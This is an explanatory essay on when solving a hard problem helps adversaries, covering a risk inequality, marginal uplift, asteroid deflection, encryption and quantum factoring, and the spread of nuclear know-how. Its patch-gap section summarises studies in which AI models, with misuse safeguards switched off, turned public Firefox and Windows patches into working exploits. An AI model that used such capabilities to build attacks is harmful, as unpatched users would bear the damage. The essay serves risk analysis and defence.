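# Can Solving a Hard Problem Help Adversaries? The Argument, the Record and the Control of Powerful Technology

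## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

A method that solves a hard problem for its makers can also solve it for people who want to do harm. For example, a locksmith makes a master key so that a building's caretaker does not have to carry two hundred keys. A burglar who steals or copies it can also open every door, and a more reliable key is also more useful to the burglar. The same reasoning comes up in debates about nuclear physics, virology, software security and artificial intelligence (AI), where the stakes are far higher.

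Luggage locks provided a small real-world test of the idea. In 2003 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began to recognise suitcase locks that its inspectors could open with master keys instead of bolt cutters. According to The Intercept (2015), the Washington Post published close-up photographs of the keys, hobbyists noticed them nearly a year later, and a security researcher used more detailed images from the website of Travel Sentry, the locks' standards body, to make files for 3D-printing copies. Laughlin (2019) reported in *How thieves can unlock your luggage* that copies still fitted suitcases from several well-known brands.

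It is much less clear whether thieves gained anything. Travel Sentry told Laughlin that most luggage thieves break bags open by force and that the leak had made no perceptible difference. Travel Sentry has an interest in defending the system, but security specialists without that interest also thought little of the locks. The Intercept reported that the computer scientist Matt Blaze sometimes picks his own because that is faster than looking for the key. The solution got out and worked for anyone who copied it, but it probably added very little to the harm that thieves could already do.

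### Five assumptions

An *adversary* here means a person, group or state that would use a solution to cause serious harm to others. A *full solution* is a method that works reliably and generally, for any user and any purpose. (A key that opens one door in three is a partial solution.) The claim that a full solution will do more harm than good rests on five assumptions:

1. The difficulty of the problem now holds adversaries back.
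2. A full solution works regardless of what its user wants it for.
3. The solution will reach adversaries.
4. Adversaries can use it with the other means they have, such as money, skill, materials and people.
5. The added harm exceeds the solution's benefits plus the harm that defenders can now prevent with it.

The luggage keys fail the first item on the list, because the locks were hardly an obstacle. Tomlinson (1853) made the same objection in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, defending open discussion of weak locks on the ground that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". That was a good reply about lockpicking, which thieves had practised long before locksmiths discussed it among themselves. It has less force for a problem that nobody has solved yet, because rogues don't know the solution either.

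The assumption about purpose is, in effect, that the solution is *dual-use*, or usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. For instance, a method for steering an asteroid away from the Earth might also steer one towards it. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) gives the most general version of this point. Nielsen starts with designers of viral gene therapies, who need to control properties such as immune evasion and the rate of spread. Someone who has learned to reduce such a property can very often increase it. Nielsen also cites quantum mechanics, which led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and concludes from cases like these that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use".

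That claim is about understanding and applies less well to finished products. A vaccine is also a solution, but a poisoner can do little with it, although the knowledge behind it may be more useful to them. Nielsen also concedes that the image of a dial that turns both ways is only a heuristic. It does not directly fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction that either sustains itself or does not. On this view, whether deeper understanding brings more good than bad is an empirical question about our universe that logic alone cannot settle.

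A solution can reach an adversary through *diffusion*, the spread of a capability by publication, sale, theft, leak or independent rediscovery. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability to a given group. The luggage keys took about twelve years to reach the general public. The lag after release is close to zero for an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer of such a model cannot recall the copies that people already have. A developer who keeps the parameters private can still apply *access control*, any rule or device that limits who may use a technology or for what purpose.

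An adversary who has the solution may still be unable to use it. A sound design for a nuclear bomb is of little use to someone without fissile material, and many techniques require *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing.

The last assumption is that an advance helps attackers more than defenders, who can read the same publication or buy the same tool. The *offence–defence balance* describes whether an advance adds more to the power to attack or to protect, and it differs from field to field. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, and that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion without showing that it holds for their own work.

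### The argument as an inequality

The assumptions can all be matters of degree, and a short formula makes it easier to see how they trade off against each other. On this account a solution is harmful on balance when

r × u × h > b + d

The symbols stand for the following:

- r is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the solution reaches an adversary within the period in question.
- u is the chance that an adversary who has the solution uses it successfully.
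- h is the extra harm that follows if the adversary succeeds.
- b is the benefit from ordinary, honest use.
- d is the harm that defenders prevent with the solution and could not have prevented without it.

The quantities h, b and d need to be measured in the same unit and over the same period. Diffusion determines r. The value of u depends largely on the adversary's other means and on whether the solution works equally well for any purpose, because a tool that is hard to misuse lowers the adversary's chance of success. If the problem's difficulty was never holding adversaries back, h is close to zero and nothing else on the left matters.

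Suppose an engineer invents a device that opens every electronic safe on the market, to help owners who have forgotten their codes. All the numbers here are invented, and the amounts are in millions of pounds over ten years. A criminal gang has a 0.5 chance of getting the device and, if it does, a 0.4 chance of managing to use it. A gang that succeeds steals 100. Without the device it would have stolen 70 by drilling safes and bribing staff, so the extra harm, h, is 30. Owners save 8 by avoiding locksmiths' bills and ruined safes, and manufacturers who test their products with the device prevent thefts worth 2.

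The left side is 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 = 6 and the right side is 8 + 2 = 10, so the device does more good than harm, by 4.

The verdict is not very robust. If the device is certain to reach the gang, r rises to 1, the left side becomes 12, and the device is harmful on balance. If the gang could have stolen only 10 without it, h rises to 90 and the left side becomes 18. Anyone arguing for or against the device must therefore address all five quantities, and in real cases most of them are guesses.

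The formula also treats the five quantities as separate, although they often change together. Publishing the design would raise r, and probably b and d as well, since more owners and manufacturers would have it. With several adversaries, the left side becomes a sum with one term for each. Multiplying chance by harm also hides the difference between a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster. A one-in-ten-thousand chance (r × u) of losing 60,000 gives the same 6 as the safe-opener, but many people would reasonably refuse to treat the two alike, particularly if nobody could recover from the rarer loss.

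### Why h has to be uplift

The symbol h stands for *uplift*: the harm an adversary can do with a solution beyond what that adversary could have done without it. In the example it is tempting to put in the full 100 that the gang steals. The left side would then be 20, twice the right side, and the device would look like a menace. But 14 of those 20 are thefts that the gang would have committed anyway, and keeping the device off the market would not have prevented them. (The subtraction assumes that a gang which fails with the device goes back to its old methods.)

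Researchers who assess AI systems usually call this idea marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the increase in risk that a model's release causes beyond the risk from existing models and other technologies. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one way to calculate it for an AI assistant: estimate the risk if the developer deploys the assistant with safeguards, then subtract the estimated risk if the developer does not deploy it. An uplift study makes a similar comparison by experiment, testing how well people perform a task with the AI and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access.

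Subtracting the risk that existing tools already pose can change a verdict in either direction. Kapoor and colleagues did this for two misuses of open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable, however, for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but the new models let people with no particular skill produce many images of a specific person. So an existing capability can still bring a large uplift if it comes to require little skill or effort.

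The same researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Taken alone, those six had not shown that open models increased the danger, though they could still be right about it.

A baseline also goes out of date. The low estimate for software flaws is from February 2024, and two years later Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in real cyberattacks. Similarly, Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that sceptics could fairly ask of early AI systems whether an adversary couldn't just Google the same information. In Nielsen's view, this objection gets weaker as systems get better at combining scattered findings into something a person can act on.

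Choosing the baseline is also difficult when models are released in a series. Under the test in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that merely replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk. That seems right for a single release. But if ten releases in a row each add 3 units of harm to what the previous one made possible, each looks minor compared with its predecessor, even though together they add 30. To measure the effect of the whole series, an assessor has to compare the last release with the world before the first. The framework also warns that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm will follow, partly because users can go on modifying the model.

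### Cost, balance and avoidance

People in these debates often conflate three conclusions. The first is that solving the problem has a downside, which is true whenever r × u × h is greater than zero. The second is that solving it is harmful on balance, which is true only if the full inequality holds. The third is that people should avoid solving it. A person can accept either of the first two and still reject the third.

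*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) is a clear example of acknowledging that research can help adversaries without opposing it. The paper argues that techniques for controlling what AI models say also serve censors, but states that the research should not halt because it is necessary to prevent serious harm. It asks researchers to take the misuse into account and work on limiting it.

Getting from "harmful on balance" to "should be avoided" takes at least two more premises. The first is that abstaining makes a difference. In the version of the safe-opener with h at 90, the harm exceeds the good by 8 over ten years. If a rival engineer would release the same device a year later, and the harm falls evenly over the decade, the first engineer's restraint prevents a net harm of only about 0.8. The second premise is that no better option exists. The engineer could sell the device only to licensed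 locksmiths, which would lower r and keep much of b, or give safe manufacturers a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders have a capability before it becomes public. Even a solution that does good on balance may be worth delaying, if a short wait would prevent more harm than the good it would forgo. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not enough by itself to decide whether to release a model, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or count what society loses when a developer holds a model back.

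### Misuse and accident

The argument concerns misuse, where a technology does what its user wants and the user wants harm, rather than accidents, where nobody intends the harm. Nielsen recounts an accident from 1954, when Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test, yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. A better understanding of the physics would have prevented that accident, but it would also have shown the designers how to get a larger explosion when they wanted one.

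Progress on a problem can reduce accidents and increase the scope for misuse at the same time, which is why the argument matters for *AI alignment*, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, note that a system aligned with its developer should cause fewer accidents and refuse more harmful requests from other users. But alignment gives no protection against a developer who means harm, which they call the "bad principal problem". They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if institutions deal with this and other side effects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, are more worried. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, and argue that many current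 alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of its catastrophic misuse, though alignment need not do so in principle.

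## How can a protective solution supply the means of attack?

Two of the five assumptions are about the solution itself: that the problem's difficulty now holds adversaries back, and that a full solution works whatever its user wants it for. A protective tool can satisfy both in several ways. It may give control over something dangerous, or show attackers a weakness that other people still have. Sometimes the difficulty was the protection, so any solution removes that protection. A tool that is only more reliable can also make long plans feasible.

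### Control in both directions

The best-known example of control is the asteroid deflector. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that any method for pushing a large asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto it. They granted that hitting the Earth is harder than missing it, but not by orders of magnitude. This "deflection dilemma" predates Sagan's warnings. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis for charitable donors, traces it to the American space writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s, although Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* suggests that Sagan may have been the first to raise it, in 1992.

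Sagan and Ostro compared the chance of a natural impact with the chance that somebody would misuse the deflector. An impact large enough to disrupt civilisation happens once every few hundred thousand years on average, so the chance of one in the next century is about one in a few thousand. They called the chance of misuse "unknown but probably much higher" and gave no figure. Odds of 1 in 5,000 per century are about 1 in 500,000 per year. If the yearly chance that a government, a cult or a careless crew sends an asteroid into the Earth is higher than that, the deflector adds more risk than the natural hazard it was meant to remove. Sagan and Ostro reminded readers that Hitler, in 1945, ordered the destruction of what Germans themselves needed to survive.

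They also thought that waiting would do little harm. A telescope survey would probably reveal a dangerous asteroid decades or centuries before it arrived, and engineers could build the deflector then. (Comets from the far reaches of the solar system may give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro considered a defence against those unaffordable anyway.) In the inequality, d, the harm that defenders can prevent by having the deflector early, is therefore close to zero, so even a small risk of misuse outweighs it.

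But the survey could also help an attacker find an asteroid to divert. In 1994, astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids at least a kilometre across, and Sagan and Ostro estimated that roughly one of these per century would pass close enough for someone to turn it towards the Earth. They put the full population at about 2,000. At the same rate, a complete catalogue would give an attacker a candidate about every five years.

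Astronomers have since found about 95% of the roughly 920 near-Earth asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimates the chance that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth at 1 in 6,000 for an average century but only 1 in 120,000 for the next, because none of the known ones is on course to do so. Surveys alone have therefore cut the estimated natural risk twentyfold. As a result, misuse of deflection technology would be the greater risk if its chance of causing an impact exceeded only about 1 in 12 million per year. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but still thinks it may be the greater risk.

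Most replies to Sagan and Ostro argue that misuse is unlikely. Founders Pledge points out that an asteroid is a very poor weapon. It would arrive months or years after the decision to use it, other countries could track it by telescope, and a target with similar technology could deflect it. It would also destroy whatever a conqueror hoped to take, and anyone who only wants mass death has easier ways to cause it. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) likewise reports that practical constraints have mostly discredited the early fears of asteroids as weapons.

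The few states that could do this already have other means of destruction, so the uplift seems small for attacks on the scale of a city. It is less clear that the uplift is small for attacks that could end civilisation, because Sagan and Ostro argued that a state with only a handful of nuclear weapons could not otherwise carry one out.

Founders Pledge also argues that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one. A defender only has to make it miss the Earth, whereas an attacker has to make it hit one small place. NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) gives some idea of how much this matters. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 170 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023) reports that the crash shortened that orbit by 33 minutes.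 If Dimorphos had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the change would have been about seven minutes. The rest came from the recoil as rock flew off the surface.

Nobody could predict the size of the recoil, and it was hard to measure precisely even afterwards. Cheng, Agrusa and Barbee (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that the crash slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second. They put the total push at between 2.2 and 4.9 times what the spacecraft alone delivered, depending on the asteroid's mass. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, have since reconstructed the debris from images and calculated a factor of 2.13. In their representative reconstruction, 4% of the ejected material supplied 71% of the extra push. A push twice as strong as planned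 is usually acceptable to a defender, but would probably make an attacker miss.

The test also showed how weak such a push is. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026), a study led by Rahil Makadia, measured a change of 11.7 micrometres per second in the pair's speed around the Sun. According to NASA, that altered a 770-day orbit by 0.15 seconds. Didymos travels about 3.5 kilometres in that time, at a speed of about 23 kilometres per second. At this rate, a shift equal to the Earth's radius would take about 1,800 orbits, or nearly 4,000 years. NASA says that DART could not have put Didymos on course for the Earth. A lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos would be much easier to move. By a rough calculation, changing its speed along its orbit by 2.7 millimetres per second would shift it by one Earth radius in about 25 years.

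This supports the claim that a working deflector is not yet a working weapon. It does not refute Sagan and Ostro, who had nuclear explosions in mind and set collisions aside partly because some methods could not provide enough deflection. Turning a deflector into a weapon may also become easier. ESA's *Hera's first images of post-impact asteroid Dimorphos* announced that the Hera spacecraft had reached Dimorphos, with the first close-up images due on 25 November 2026. Better measurements of how asteroids respond to a blow will help anyone who wants to aim one, whatever the target, which is a small-scale example of Nielsen's point about deep understanding.

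An accident may be more likely than an attack. Kendal and colleagues still consider it legitimate to worry that a deflection could send an asteroid through a *gravitational keyhole*, a small region of space near a planet where the planet's gravity would put the asteroid on course to hit it on a later pass. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021) uses Apophis, an asteroid that is not currently a threat, to argue for precaution about any mission near such an object, including private missions. According to the summary on the EA Forum, Ord suggests considering restricting research to deflection methods that cannot change a trajectory accurately, because they could make an asteroid miss but would be of little use for making one hit.

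### A remedy that reveals the weakness

Deflectors remain largely hypothetical, but every week software companies publish solutions that help attackers. A *patch* is a change to a program that removes a flaw, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of one. Once a company releases a patch, anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one to see roughly where the flaw was. The patch protects users who install it, but it also helps attackers write an exploit to use against those who haven't.

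The period between a patch's publication and its installation is the *patch gap*. Many organisations take weeks to install a patch, and not always out of carelessness. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched, and that technical teams often have to test a patch first or shut systems down to install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports for its Firefox browser private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. However, Firefox's source code is public, so the fix is visible, often before the update reaches any users.

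Attackers may well learn of a flaw from the patch that fixes it, so Tomlinson's defence of publishing the weaknesses of locks, that rogues know them already, does not work here. For a long time attackers needed scarce skills and several weeks to exploit such a flaw, and defenders had those weeks to update. In 2017 the WannaCry attack came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used. The security company Mandiant looked at 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit.

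*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that delay AI removes. An *N-day* is a flaw that is already public but that some users have not yet patched. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took 18 recent patches to the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Six Claude models, with their safeguards against misuse switched off, had three attempts at each patch. They received the public change, a severity rating and copies of the software from before and after the fix, but had no internet access and none of Mozilla's private notes. An automatic checker counted an attempt as a success only if it worked on the old version and failed on the new one.

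The models first had to trigger the flaw and crash the software. Claude Opus 4.5 did this for 2 of the 18 patches, the newer Opus 4.8 for 11, and Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, for 14. They then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a file the program could not normally access. Mythos Preview did so for eight patches, Opus 4.8 for two, and two older models for one each. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These patches appeared in Firefox's public code a median of 19 days before the update was released.

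Source code was not necessary. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on 21 flaws in Microsoft Windows, whose source code is private, and Mythos Preview produced eight full exploits at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in an organisation, and it forces a restart only on day eleven.

Anthropic sells these models and benefits if they look capable, so it helps that another group found something similar with a different model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research summaries, includes a report of 29 October 2026 by Aiden Ament and colleagues. They used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed no more than one click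 from the victim.

A successful attack requires more than an exploit. Xiao and colleagues tested only one component of Firefox, and they note that a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But attackers are also getting faster. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, describes one flaw that attackers used 20 hours after its disclosure and another that they used in under ten hours. The article does not establish that AI was responsible in either case.

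This doesn't make patches a bad idea, but it does change the expected losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 computers share a flaw. If the supplier says nothing and doesn't fix it, there is a 30% chance that attackers find the flaw themselves and break into every machine, an expected loss of 300 machines. If the supplier publishes a patch, attackers are certain to learn of the flaw but can break into only the machines that haven't been updated. If they need a month to build an exploit, 950 owners have updated by then and attackers get 50 machines. If they need only an afternoon, perhaps only 300 owners have updated and attackers get 700 machines, which makes publishing worse than silence, at least over this short period.

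Silence is still a poor policy because it would leave the flaw in every machine for the next person who finds it. It is better to shorten the gap, as Mozilla has done by moving its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Unlike an asteroid deflector, a patch becomes less useful to attackers as more owners install it, and almost useless to them once everyone has. The harm is worst for equipment that owners can rarely update, such as medical devices and industrial controls.

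### Difficulty as the protection

According to Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over*, Sagan also wrote about Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose inhabitants drained a marsh to improve public health. The marsh had also kept their enemies out, and once it was gone those enemies destroyed the city. The solution harmed the Camarinans because the problem it removed had been protecting them, not because it gave attackers anything to use.

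Modern encryption relies on unsolved problems deliberately. One of the most widely used systems, RSA, depends on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy while *factoring*, or recovering the primes from their product, is very hard when the primes are large. A toy version with tiny numbers shows why the whole system depends on this:

1. The recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
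2. The recipient subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. The recipient chooses a public number, 3, and a private number, 7. These fit together because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20.
4. The recipient publishes 33 and 3, and keeps everything else secret.
5. A sender who wants to transmit the message 4 calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
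6. The recipient calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which is the message.

An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31. To read the message, the eavesdropper needs the private number, 7, which is easy to work out from 20, and 20 is easy to work out from the two primes. The security therefore depends entirely on how hard it is to factor 33 into 3 and 11. That is easy for 33, but in practice the public number usually has 617 digits, and no publicly known method can factor one on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time.

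Anyone with a fast, general method for factoring could therefore break every RSA key. They could also forge the digital signatures that computers use to check that an update comes from its supplier. The first two assumptions hold here about as fully as they ever do. Attackers can still steal keys or trick people, but they have no other equally general method of attack, and no version of the factoring method works only for honest users. The everyday benefits of fast factoring are slight.

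A method already exists in principle. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits, could factor large numbers efficiently. Nobody has built one that is large and reliable enough, but the estimated number of *qubits* it would need, the basic units of such a machine, has fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 617-digit number would take 20 million. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million, running for less than a week. Early in 2026 researchers at the company Iceberg Quantum lowered it to below 100,000, assuming a more demanding way of correcting errors. The quantum computers of 2025 had around a thousand qubits at best. The estimates fell because people found better methods, which can happen without visible progress in hardware.

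AI is also finding weaknesses in the mathematics directly. Xiao and colleagues' team at Anthropic has announced two attacks it discovered with Claude. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The other targets a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a key shared by sender and recipient. Neither attack factors large numbers or breaks a standard in current use. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, and full AES scrambles data through more rounds than the shortened version.

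The defence against fast factoring is to use cryptography that doesn't depend on factoring being hard. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three replacement standards. Two rest on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, that nobody knows how to solve efficiently with a quantum computer. The third, a signature scheme, uses only *hash functions*, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse, so it should remain secure even if someone solves the lattice problems. NIST's draft timetable of November 2024 would discourage use of the common 617-digit version of RSA after 2030 and prohibit it after 2035.

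The new standards still depend on unsolved problems, which people hope are harder than the one they replace. The HAWK result shows that this hope can be wrong. It is best to find a weakness while a scheme is still a candidate, when it only creates some work for the designers, because the same weakness in a standard that a billion devices use would be an emergency.

Replacement also comes too late for some secrets. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a suitable machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses the problem as a simple inequality. There is trouble if

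x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to change to new encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old kind. A hospital that must protect records for 15 years and needs 8 years to replace its systems is in trouble if the machine arrives within 23. It should have started already if it expects one in 20.

So a solution to factoring could do catastrophic harm or almost none, depending on how many people have changed their encryption by the time someone finds it. The deflector, by contrast, would be just as dangerous whenever it arrived.

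### Reliability and long plans

A tool can also help an adversary without doing anything new, simply by failing less often. If every step of a plan has to work, and the steps fail independently, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is the chance of success at one step multiplied by itself once for each step:

P = pⁿ

Here p is the reliability of each step and n is the number of steps. At 80% per step, a ten-step plan succeeds 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 0.99¹⁰ = 90% of the time. The tool has improved by about a quarter at each step, and the plan has become more than eight times as likely to work. The effect is larger still for longer plans:

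| Reliability per step | Ten-step plan succeeds | Fifty-step plan succeeds | Steps before the chance falls to about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

This is why the definition of a full solution includes reliability. Suppose a gang of fraudsters must get ten forged documents past ten different clerks, any of whom would call the police if they spotted a forgery. A forger who succeeds four times in five would be nearly worthless to them, even though each document would probably pass on its own, while one who succeeds 99 times in 100 would make the fraud a reasonable risk.

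The formula exaggerates the effect when people can notice a mistake and try again. Retrying each failed step once raises the success rate per step from 80% to 96%, and the ten-step plan then succeeds 66% of the time. With a third attempt, the plan succeeds 92% of the time, slightly more often than with the 99% tool and no retries. So an adversary who can check each result in private may already get most of the benefit from a tool that often fails. Higher reliability helps most where mistakes are hidden, irreversible or likely to attract attention.

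Xiao and colleagues' results show that a model can trigger a flaw without doing so reliably. Opus 4.8 could trigger 11 of the 18 Firefox flaws within three attempts. When the researchers gave it 50 attempts at each flaw, it succeeded every time on only one, while Mythos Preview did so on seven. An attacker working at home, with an automatic way to check each attempt, may only have to pay for more attempts. Reliability would matter far more if every failure set off an alarm.

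Greater reliability helps defenders with long tasks in the same way. Moving a hospital to new encryption might take fifty steps, all of which must go right to keep patients' records secret and readable. A tool that is 80% reliable per step would almost certainly fail without constant checking, while one that is 99.9% reliable would succeed 95% of the time.

Defenders may even gain more than attackers from better reliability. An attacker often needs only one success in many attempts, and someone who can try the 11% plan ten times without getting caught has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. A hospital cannot run its migration ten times and keep the best result. Unreliable tools therefore tend to favor whoever can tolerate failure, which is often the attacker, and better reliability removes some of that advantage. An attacker who gets only one chance doesn't have this advantage.

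### A test, with vaccines as the contrast

One way to tell whether a solution would help an attacker is to describe what it does without mentioning its purpose. A deflector changes an asteroid's course by a chosen amount, a factoring method recovers the primes behind any public key, and a very reliable assistant carries out fifty instructions in a row without a mistake. It is easy to imagine an adversary who would want any of these. By contrast, a measles vaccine makes its recipient immune to measles, so someone who stole a crate of it could only sell it or immunise people.

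The Firefox patches would pass the test if that were the only question, because a patch only removes a flaw from one copy of a program. So the test also needs to cover whether releasing the solution reveals to attackers a weakness that other people still have. Releasing a patch does this, but releasing a measles vaccine doesn't, because everybody already knew that unvaccinated people can catch measles.

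A solution that fails the test may still do far more good than harm, as patches do. The test also applies only to the finished product, not to the research behind it. Even a finished vaccine could help people who intend to spread a disease. They could vaccinate their own side first, which would make the attack less dangerous to themselves and might remove a reason not to carry it out. Vaccinating the intended victims as well would take away most of that advantage.

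## How have powerful solutions reached adversaries, and how long did it take?

In the cases below, powerful solutions took from four weeks to more than twenty years to reach adversaries. The time depends heavily on what counts as reaching them, because a country can obtain a design years before it has anything that works.

### Theft: the Soviet atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British atomic project during the Second World War and moved to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1944. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he later admitted that he had spied for the Soviet Union since 1942. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that Fuchs gave Soviet scientists data on plutonium that they could not have measured themselves, because they had no samples. Holloway says Fuchs probably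 also gave them a rather detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Americans tested that bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a near copy about four years later, in August 1949.

The information took months to reach the Soviet Union, but building the bomb took four years. Soviet scientists and workers spent most of that time on things spies could not supply, such as uranium and a working reactor. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining or prospecting. Problems with the first plutonium production reactor shut it down for a year, and the target date, originally 1947, slipped twice.

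Estimates of the time that spying saved are fairly close to each other:

- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), prepared for members of the US Congress, put it at 18 months or more.
- The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, whom Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) quotes, said one or two years at most.
- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years.
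- Holloway, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), believes that stolen secrets saved months or even years.

The committee's figure is the least useful of these for judging Fuchs because it covers four people together and the whole Soviet programme up to 1951. One of the four, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union a year after the Soviet test and may have passed on nothing before then. All the estimates are guesses about what would have happened without the spying, and some of the people making them had a stake in the answer. Flerov, for example, had worked on the bomb. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the credit for it, and the scientists were angry enough to publish the secret record in reply.

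If the theft saved six months to two years, the Soviet Union would otherwise have had its first bomb between February 1950 and August 1951. That fits a 1946 CIA forecast, mentioned in History Today, that it might have one between 1950 and 1953. The theft probably brought forward a bomb that the Soviet Union would have built anyway. Soviet scientists also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which may have helped about as much as the theft. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that it saved a year on their first experimental reactor.

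Stolen information can also go unused for a while. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and a Soviet agent got its report to Moscow by October. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Kurchatov did not see the report until about November 1942.

### Sale: the Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan stole and later sold designs for the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for power stations or, if the process goes further, for bombs. From 1972 Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment consortium Urenco. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German designs in late 1974 because his employers wanted him to translate them into Dutch. He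 left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, about three and a half years after Khan saw the designs, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Laufer considers the list of suppliers more important than the technical knowledge. Pakistan could buy many components from European companies that already made them.

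Khan then reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*, he essentially reversed his purchasing network and used it to sell. Iran may have received centrifuge drawings in about 1987 and its first components in about 1989. Libya received 20 complete centrifuges, and parts for 200 more, from 1997. Transfers to North Korea may have begun around the same time, but those dates are very uncertain and North Korea denies having bought enrichment technology. Counting from 1974, the designs took about 13 years to reach Iran and 23 to reach Libya.

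A seller has to find buyers who trust him. According to a memo that inspectors found in 1995, in 1990 Khan offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraq apparently declined because it suspected a sting, much as Beria had distrusted the British report.

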